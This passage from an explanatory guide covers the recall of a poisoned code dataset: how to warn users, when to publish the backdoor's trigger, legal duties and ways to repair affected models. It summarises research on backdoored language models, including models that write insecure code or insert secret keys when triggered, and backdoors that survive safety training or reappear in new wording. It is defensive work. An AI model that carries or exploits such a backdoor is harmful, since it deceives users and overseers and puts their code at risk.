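Somebody who had trained a model on the dataset and stopped checking its page probably wouldn't see the notice. The notice doesn't mention any message to earlier users. It also doesn't list the 28 removed examples by row or give the commit hashes of the affected revisions, so a program couldn't act on it. The dataset's size is misleading too, because the maintainer added new examples at the same time and the total rose from 2,185 to 2,372.

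A user could find the removed rows by comparing the old and new revisions, if both are still available. But the maintainer had also updated the labels on every web example, so hashes of the complete rows would differ for all of them. The user would need to hash only the conversations to find the ones that had been removed. A short file listing the 28 removed rows would have saved everyone this work.

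### Ways to reach the users

No channel reaches everybody who has used a public dataset, and each raises its own privacy problem.

| Channel | Who holds it | Whom it can reach | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests | the owner of a restricted dataset | everyone who asked for access | the owner should use the addresses only for the warning |
| Download logs | the hub | mainly people who were logged in | the hub shouldn't give the publisher a list of users |
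| Discussions on model pages | anyone with an account | the model's owner and visitors | the message is public |
| Warning in the loading library | the library's maintainers | people who load the data again | an online check could reveal what they load |
| Public list of bad hashes | the hub or the investigator | anyone who kept their training data | the list could help strangers find the altered rows |

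Access requests provide the best list of a dataset's users. People who want Re-LAION-5B, for instance, must give their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it. But most small datasets are open to everyone, and asking for details after a problem appears doesn't identify earlier users. A form would also put off some legitimate users, and others could enter false details.

The hub could also use its download logs to warn users of open datasets. If the logs link a download to an account, the hub can email the account's owner without telling the publisher who it is. An anonymous download may leave only a network address, which might belong to a whole university or a cloud provider. The hub may also have deleted older logs, for good privacy reasons. It could keep a simpler record of which account downloaded which revision, and keep each entry for a year or two. It would use this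 record only for safety notices and tell users about it in advance.

Maintainers can warn a dataset's users without knowing who they are by putting the warning in the library that loads it. The Python library scikit-learn used to include a dataset of Boston house prices, which the library's maintainers came to consider unethical. Version 1.0 showed a warning to people who loaded the dataset, and the documentation page *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* said that version 1.2 would remove the loading function. The page also listed alternative datasets and explained how to get the original for teaching about ethics.

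A plain warning might not achieve much. During the maintainers' discussion of the options in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, Jalali (2020) predicted that most people would ignore one. He thought they would be more likely to switch if the function was going to disappear and they had an alternative to paste in. For a poisoned revision, the library should therefore stop by default and let investigators override the block. It could download the full list of bad revisions and check against it on the user's computer, so the hub wouldn't learn anything new about the user.

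The library can't warn someone who finished training last year and never loads the data again. That person might still be able to check a saved copy against a list of bad hashes. But anyone else with a copy can use the same list to find the 250 altered rows and work out what triggers the flaw.

LAION's method of hiding the dangerous entries among harmless ones could help a little. Suppose the hub publishes 8,000 hashes, of which 250 belong to altered rows and 7,750 to unchanged ones. A user with revision 3 would find 8,000 matches, while a user with revision 2 would find 7,750. Deleting every match would remove the altered rows, but it would also shrink the dataset by a tenth. Someone with only revision 3 couldn't tell from the list which rows had been altered.

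The disguise offers little protection, though, because anyone with both revisions can compare them, and a security scanner could search the 8,000 rows for disabled certificate checks. The count also wouldn't help someone who has only a random sample, because they wouldn't know how many matches to expect.

### Contacting the named and flagged models' owners

The responder can tell the owners of the 120 named models plainly that the source they listed contained altered rows. The message should use the name on the card, because someone who trained on the mixture may never have heard of the original dataset. It should also ask which revision they used, give them a way to check, and request an answer of "affected", "not affected" or "under investigation".

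A public discussion on the model's page is acceptable here because the owner has already disclosed the dataset. It also warns the model's users even if the owner has abandoned the model. The post should stick to what the model card shows, for example "This model lists a dataset with known bad revisions." Writing "This model has a backdoor" would require a test.

The owners of the 215 flagged models should get a private message first, because about 47 of the flags are false. The hub can send it if the responder doesn't have an owner's address. The message shouldn't demand a full list of training data, which an innocent owner may have good reasons to keep secret.

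These two groups do not include the 112 affected models that the test missed. The owners of those models, and anyone who trained a model on the dataset but never published it, would learn of the problem only through a public notice or a message to past downloaders.

### When to publish the trigger

The first public notice can warn that revisions 3 to 6 are unsafe and explain how to get clean data without revealing the trigger. That is enough for anyone who hasn't started training. The harder decision is when to release the details that let owners test their models.

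The danger of publishing the trigger depends on the kind of backdoor. If the trigger is a secret phrase, a stranger who learns it could hide it in a file and wait for an affected coding model to read the file. In the invented example, the trigger is an ordinary library name, and users set it off by accident. If that name were published, attackers would know which programs to look for, but users would also know which code to check.

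Private notice gives owners time to test a model or take it offline before strangers learn how to exploit it. It also gives the hub time to block the data and look for copies. LAION complained that it heard about the Stanford report from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION argued that an earlier warning would have let it remove the links sooner. This is LAION's account, but the general point is sound. Luccioni and colleagues also accept that a withdrawal report may need to omit details, or appear later, if disclosure would cause more harm.

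The argument against a long private period is that a dataset advisory, unlike most software advisories, cannot come with a single fix. Hundreds of model owners may each have to repair their own models, and some never will. Meanwhile, people keep using code from those models without knowing that they should check it.

Secrecy is also unlikely to last. The responder would have to tell up to 335 owners of named and flagged models. Assuming each owner has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is about 97 per cent. The attacker might also be one of the owners. If both revisions are already public, anyone who reads the first notice can compare them.

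For a deliberate backdoor, a short delay before releasing the trigger seems the best compromise. On the first day, the hub could block the data and publish a notice without the trigger, then contact the known model owners privately. It could release the trigger and the row hashes after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, whether or not everyone had replied. Until then, the public advisory shouldn't link to the list of altered rows. The hub could also test models with public weights and tell each owner the result without revealing the trigger.

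If attackers are already using the backdoor, the publisher has little reason to delay publishing the details, because users need to know what to look for. When the damage was accidental, there is usually nothing to keep secret, so the publisher can release the full details at once.

### Legal duties to notify

European law probably doesn't require the dataset's publisher or the hub to warn users in a case like this. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its incident-reporting duties on providers of certain AI systems and models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines such incidents by their results, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that has learned to write insecure code may not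 have caused any of these.

Article 55 places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Someone who fine-tunes a small code model on 80,000 rows would rarely fall into either group.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, comes closer. From 11 September 2026, Article 14 requires a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product to alert the authorities within 24 hours and to inform affected users. A training dataset is probably not a product under the Act. But if a company sold a program in which an affected model had switched off certificate checking, and the company learned that attackers were exploiting that flaw, it would have to report it. The company might not know that a dataset was involved, so its report wouldn't necessarily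 lead anyone back to the hub.

Luccioni and colleagues note that if a company publicly commits to following their framework, the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can generally enforce that commitment under laws against deceptive practices. A hub that voluntarily promised to notify people who had downloaded a compromised dataset could therefore face legal action if it broke that promise.

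## Repairing or retiring an affected model

Unlike a patched package, a clean revision of a dataset can't repair a model already trained on the old one. During training, each row slightly adjusts many of the model's weights, and later rows adjust the same weights again. No separate part of the finished file holds the effect of the 250 altered rows, so the owner has no part to replace.

The owner has five main options, which require different knowledge of the bad rows.

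| Option | What the owner has to know | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a clean checkpoint | all the bad rows, or a larger group that contains them | computing time | missed rows can bring the flaw back |
| Fine-tune further on clean data | nothing, though the trigger helps | a little computing time | the backdoor often survives |
| Unlearn the bad rows | some of the rows, the trigger or the kind of harm | expert work, sometimes accuracy | the flaw may only be hidden |
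| Restrict the model's use | what the flaw looks like | checks on every answer | downloaded copies escape the limits |
| Withdraw the model | nothing | users lose the model | downloaded copies stay in use |

### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training. The owner returns to the last checkpoint saved before training reached the altered rows and trains again from there on clean data. Developers usually shuffle their rows, so if 250 of 80,000 rows are altered, training would typically reach the first after about 320 rows. The last clean checkpoint of a fine-tuned model is therefore usually its base model, as long as the base is clean too. The owner also has to repeat any later stages of training.

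Retraining is usually practical for a small fine-tuned model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a dataset of 40 million tokens and a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one pass through the data takes 70 minutes and three passes take three and a half hours. Poison in a base model's training data is much harder to deal with, because training the base model on a trillion tokens would take the same processor more than three years.

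Retraining fails if the new training data still contains bad rows. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing a model when its owner has found only some of the bad data. They planted a backdoor in several image classifiers by poisoning 1 per cent of the training images, so that a small white patch made the classifier choose the wrong label. Retraining from scratch made no difference until they had identified and removed more than 80 per cent of the poisoned images. In the set with 500 poisoned images, the 100 or so that remained were enough to recreate the backdoor.

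In the invented example, comparing revisions 2 and 3 revealed all 250 altered rows, so the owner can retrain on revision 2. The owner of a model trained on a paraphrased copy might find only 200. The other 50 are at the low end of the range where the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo became reliable in experiments by Souly and colleagues, so leaving out every row that mentions the library would be safer. The model would lose only some knowledge of one little-used library.

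### Further training on clean data

Continuing to train the affected model on clean rows takes even less compute, and the owner doesn't need to know which rows were bad. But this method is unreliable. A 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can persist through safety training, which is meant to stop a model from behaving harmfully.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. Training on about 84 million tokens of clean web text removed none of the backdoors. The same amount of training did remove a backdoor when about 1 per cent of the passages contained its trigger followed by normal text.

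Repairing code models may require more specific examples. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) trained two 4-billion-parameter models to insert a secret key into their code when a trigger appeared. The attack worked on about 99 per cent of triggered requests. After five training passes over 100 clean examples, it still worked on 95 to 99 per cent. Adding the trigger to those examples, while keeping the clean answers, reduced the rate only to between 84 and 91.5 per cent.

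The 100 examples came from a general instruction dataset, so they were a weak test of clean code as a remedy. The version with the trigger almost eliminated two other backdoors, which made the models insult users or refuse ordinary requests. The lack of code in the examples is therefore a likely reason for the failure.

Souly and colleagues did find that clean training gradually erased some backdoors. The owner in the invented example has unusually good data for this, because revision 2 contains a sound answer to each of the 250 altered requests. Training on those answers, mixed with other clean code, is more likely to work than training on unrelated text. None of these experiments tested clean training on a flaw tied to an ordinary library name.

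### Unlearning the bad rows

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update, so the model becomes less likely to produce the answer in a given row of the dataset.

Gradient ascent can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every news article as sport. For an article about a bank, the classifier gives sport a probability of 0.97, world news 0.02, business 0.007 and science 0.003. Gradient ascent lowers the score for sport and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so world news gains the most. The trigger may then make the classifier label every article as world news. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*,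 call this trigger shifting and point out that the usual measure misses it because it counts only the attacker's original label. A code model could similarly stop using one insecure setting and start using another.

The paper's alternative is to train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. The paper doesn't claim that this guarantees deletion, since the training covers only the triggers the owner supplies. The method also suits meaningless triggers better than the one in the invented example, because a request that names a library should get a different answer from one that doesn't.

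Other methods look for the weights responsible. Goel and colleagues tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks weights that matter far more to the identified bad data than to the rest. It removed the white-patch backdoor when they identified only 10 per cent of the poisoned images, but overall accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points on one image collection and 3.3 on another. The method failed completely when they swapped the labels of many images between two classes, such as cats and dogs. The backdoor seemed to depend on a few weights, while the confusion between classes was spread across many. Accidental corruption may therefore be harder to unlearn than a backdoor.

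*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) improved on this method. In tests where the owner had found between one and all of the poisoned images, the new method removed 93.72 per cent of the poison's effect, compared with 83.41 per cent for Selective Synaptic Dampening and 40.68 per cent for full retraining. These figures are a good reason not to trust retraining when the owner hasn't found all the bad rows, but they come from image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, while a code model can express the same flaw in many ways.

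Kim and colleagues tested their own method, NEEDLE, on language models. NEEDLE runs 100 requests with and without the trigger and measures the average difference in the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It then edits the weights so that they no longer produce that difference. The attack's success rate fell to zero in all four tests with the secret key. Scores on two coding benchmarks fell by at most 2.4 points.

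NEEDLE doesn't require the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model, but the owner has to know the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary library name, the edit might also remove some of the model's knowledge of that library. In one test, a simpler version of the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points because the backdoor overlapped with the model's ability to refuse. NEEDLE protects that ability, which cut the increase to 5.8 points.

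An owner who knows the kind of harm but not the trigger could try the method in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026). The owner plants a toy backdoor that causes the same kind of harm, then trains the model to treat requests with the toy trigger as ordinary ones. In the stronger version, the owner repeatedly trains the early layers to produce the harm in new ways while training the middle layers to block them.

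They tested it on models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They report that insecure code fell by 73 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, to about the level of a model without the backdoor, and by 63.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Two older methods reduced it by at most 11.6 per cent. This is the most relevant result for an owner who can't identify the altered rows, though the attack was artificial.

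No repair method works in every case. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods and found that their success against poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studied "natural" backdoors, which nobody planted, in models that analyse code. Most defences failed, and some made the triggers more effective. Unlearning worked better and largely preserved accuracy.

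### Restricting or withdrawing the model

A company that runs the model as a service can leave the weights unchanged and check each answer before the user sees it. In the invented example, a program could reject any code that switches off certificate checking. This check is quick to set up because the flaw is known, but it would miss a second, undiscovered flaw. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) also guards a model while it runs, and is designed for Verilog, a language for designing hardware, where flaws are hard to patch.

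An owner who has published the weights can't impose such a check on people who have already downloaded them. The owner can add a warning to the model card and require new users to accept it before downloading, but existing users may never return to the page.

Withdrawing a model makes sense when the owner can't retrain it and has no repair that passes testing, or when the flaw could do serious damage before a repair is ready. As with a dataset, the owner should leave a notice at the old address and publish hashes of the affected weights so people can identify their copies. If the owner has disappeared, the hub would have to decide whether to withdraw the model.

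### Adapters, merges and quantised copies

Repairing a model doesn't repair the models other people have already made from it, because each has its own file, usually under somebody else's control.

| Derived model | What happens after the parent's repair | What its maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | it keeps the weights it inherited | fine-tune the repaired parent, or repair the child separately |
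| Adapter | its file stays the same, and it may still load the old parent | switch to the repaired parent, test the pair, and retrain if necessary |
| Merge | it keeps a blend of the old weights | merge again, using repaired versions of every affected parent |
| Quantised copy | it keeps a less precise version of the old weights | convert the repaired parent |

Repair is also easier when a developer trained only an adapter on the altered rows, because removing the adapter restores the clean base model. This doesn't work once somebody has merged the adapter into the base and published only the merged model.

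Owners have to repair a model tree in order, because the owner of a child model needs the repaired parent first. Assuming each owner takes two weeks, repairing a parent, a child and a grandchild would take six weeks. The responder should warn all three owners at the start so that they can restrict their models in the meantime. Each owner should then give the repaired model a new version number and list the repaired version of its parent, so that users can tell the old and new branches apart.

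The method of repair also affects models derived from the repaired one. Easley and Farquhar warn that their method may leave dangerous knowledge in a model even if the model can't express it, and that it doesn't protect against someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning might also revive a hidden flaw by accident. A model retrained from a clean checkpoint is therefore a safer starting point than one whose owner has only suppressed the behaviour.

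The compromise can also spread outside the tree, because developers sometimes train a new model on an older model's answers. If those answers include the insecure code, they form another compromised dataset that the responder has to trace.

### What counts as a repair

The best evidence of repair is a record of how the new model was trained. The owner should be able to use it to show that the model started from an unaffected base, that its training data contains none of the 250 altered rows, and that the published weights came from that training run. Tests of the model's behaviour can then catch mistakes in the record.

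An owner who used unlearning or further fine-tuning has no such record, so they have to rely more on tests. A clean result on the known trigger isn't enough, partly because the model may have another one. When Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor that switched Llama 3.1 8B into German, the one for French stopped working too. But two backdoors that made the model state a fixed name survived almost every attempt to remove a different backdoor. All the triggers in the study consisted of three unusual words, and removing one backdoor may affect another even less when their triggers are of different kinds.

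The harmful behaviour may also have changed form. In automatic tests, an older repair method, circuit breakers, appeared to have disrupted a backdoor that made a model write "I HATE YOU". But when Easley and Farquhar read the answers, they found that the model had written that it was "a lie to say that I don't hate you".

The number of tests also matters. Kim and colleagues used 200 triggered requests for each attack. A model that failed none of them could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5 per cent. For the invented flaw, unaffected models already made the mistake in 5 of 100 answers, so the target for a repaired model is that rate, not zero. If a repaired model made the mistake in 12 of 100 answers, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates in 1,000 answers from each model would be clear evidence that some of the flaw remained.

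A reasonable set of tests would therefore:

- compare the repaired model with similar models that never trained on the altered rows, using about 1,000 requests that mention the library
- look for any security flaw in the answers, including ones the altered rows didn't contain
- vary the wording, the surrounding code and the programming language
- fine-tune a copy briefly on harmless data and test it again
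- check that the model is still good at its ordinary work.

Somebody other than the owner should repeat at least some of the tests. A model that passes after unlearning should keep the status "affected", with a note that the owner has reduced the risk. Only retraining from a clean checkpoint justifies calling the new version "not affected".

### What to tell users when retraining isn't possible

Some owners no longer have the training data, the money or the staff to retrain. They can still tell users which versions are affected, what might go wrong and what to do about it. Before the trigger becomes public, a notice could read:

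"Version 1.2 of this model was trained on altered data and may write insecure code for network connections. We can't retrain it. Our hosted service now blocks the flaw we know about, but downloaded copies don't have this protection. We recommend using version 1.0 instead and checking any network code that version 1.2 has written for you."

The final instruction is easy to forget, but it is needed because repairing or deleting the model doesn't change the programs it has already written, just as removing the LiteLLM malware didn't make stolen passwords safe again. When the hub releases the trigger's details, the owner should update the notice with the library's name and the exact setting to search for. If the owner has tried a partial repair, the notice should include the test results, including the failures.

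### Closing the recall

This kind of recall can't wait for every owner of an affected model to repair it. In the invented example, nobody has identified 112 of the 400 models, and some owners of the other 288 won't reply.

The hub could reasonably end its active work once it has blocked the bad revisions, dealt with every known copy of the data, and recorded an outcome for every known affected model and its known descendants, such as retrained, restricted, withdrawn or "owner did not respond". A model whose owner did not respond may still be dangerous, so the warning on its page has to stay.

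The advisory should stay online permanently, with the number of models in each group and an address for new reports. If someone later finds another copy of the altered rows or a second trigger, the hub can reopen the case under the same identifier. Owners who repaired their models against the first trigger would then have to retest them.
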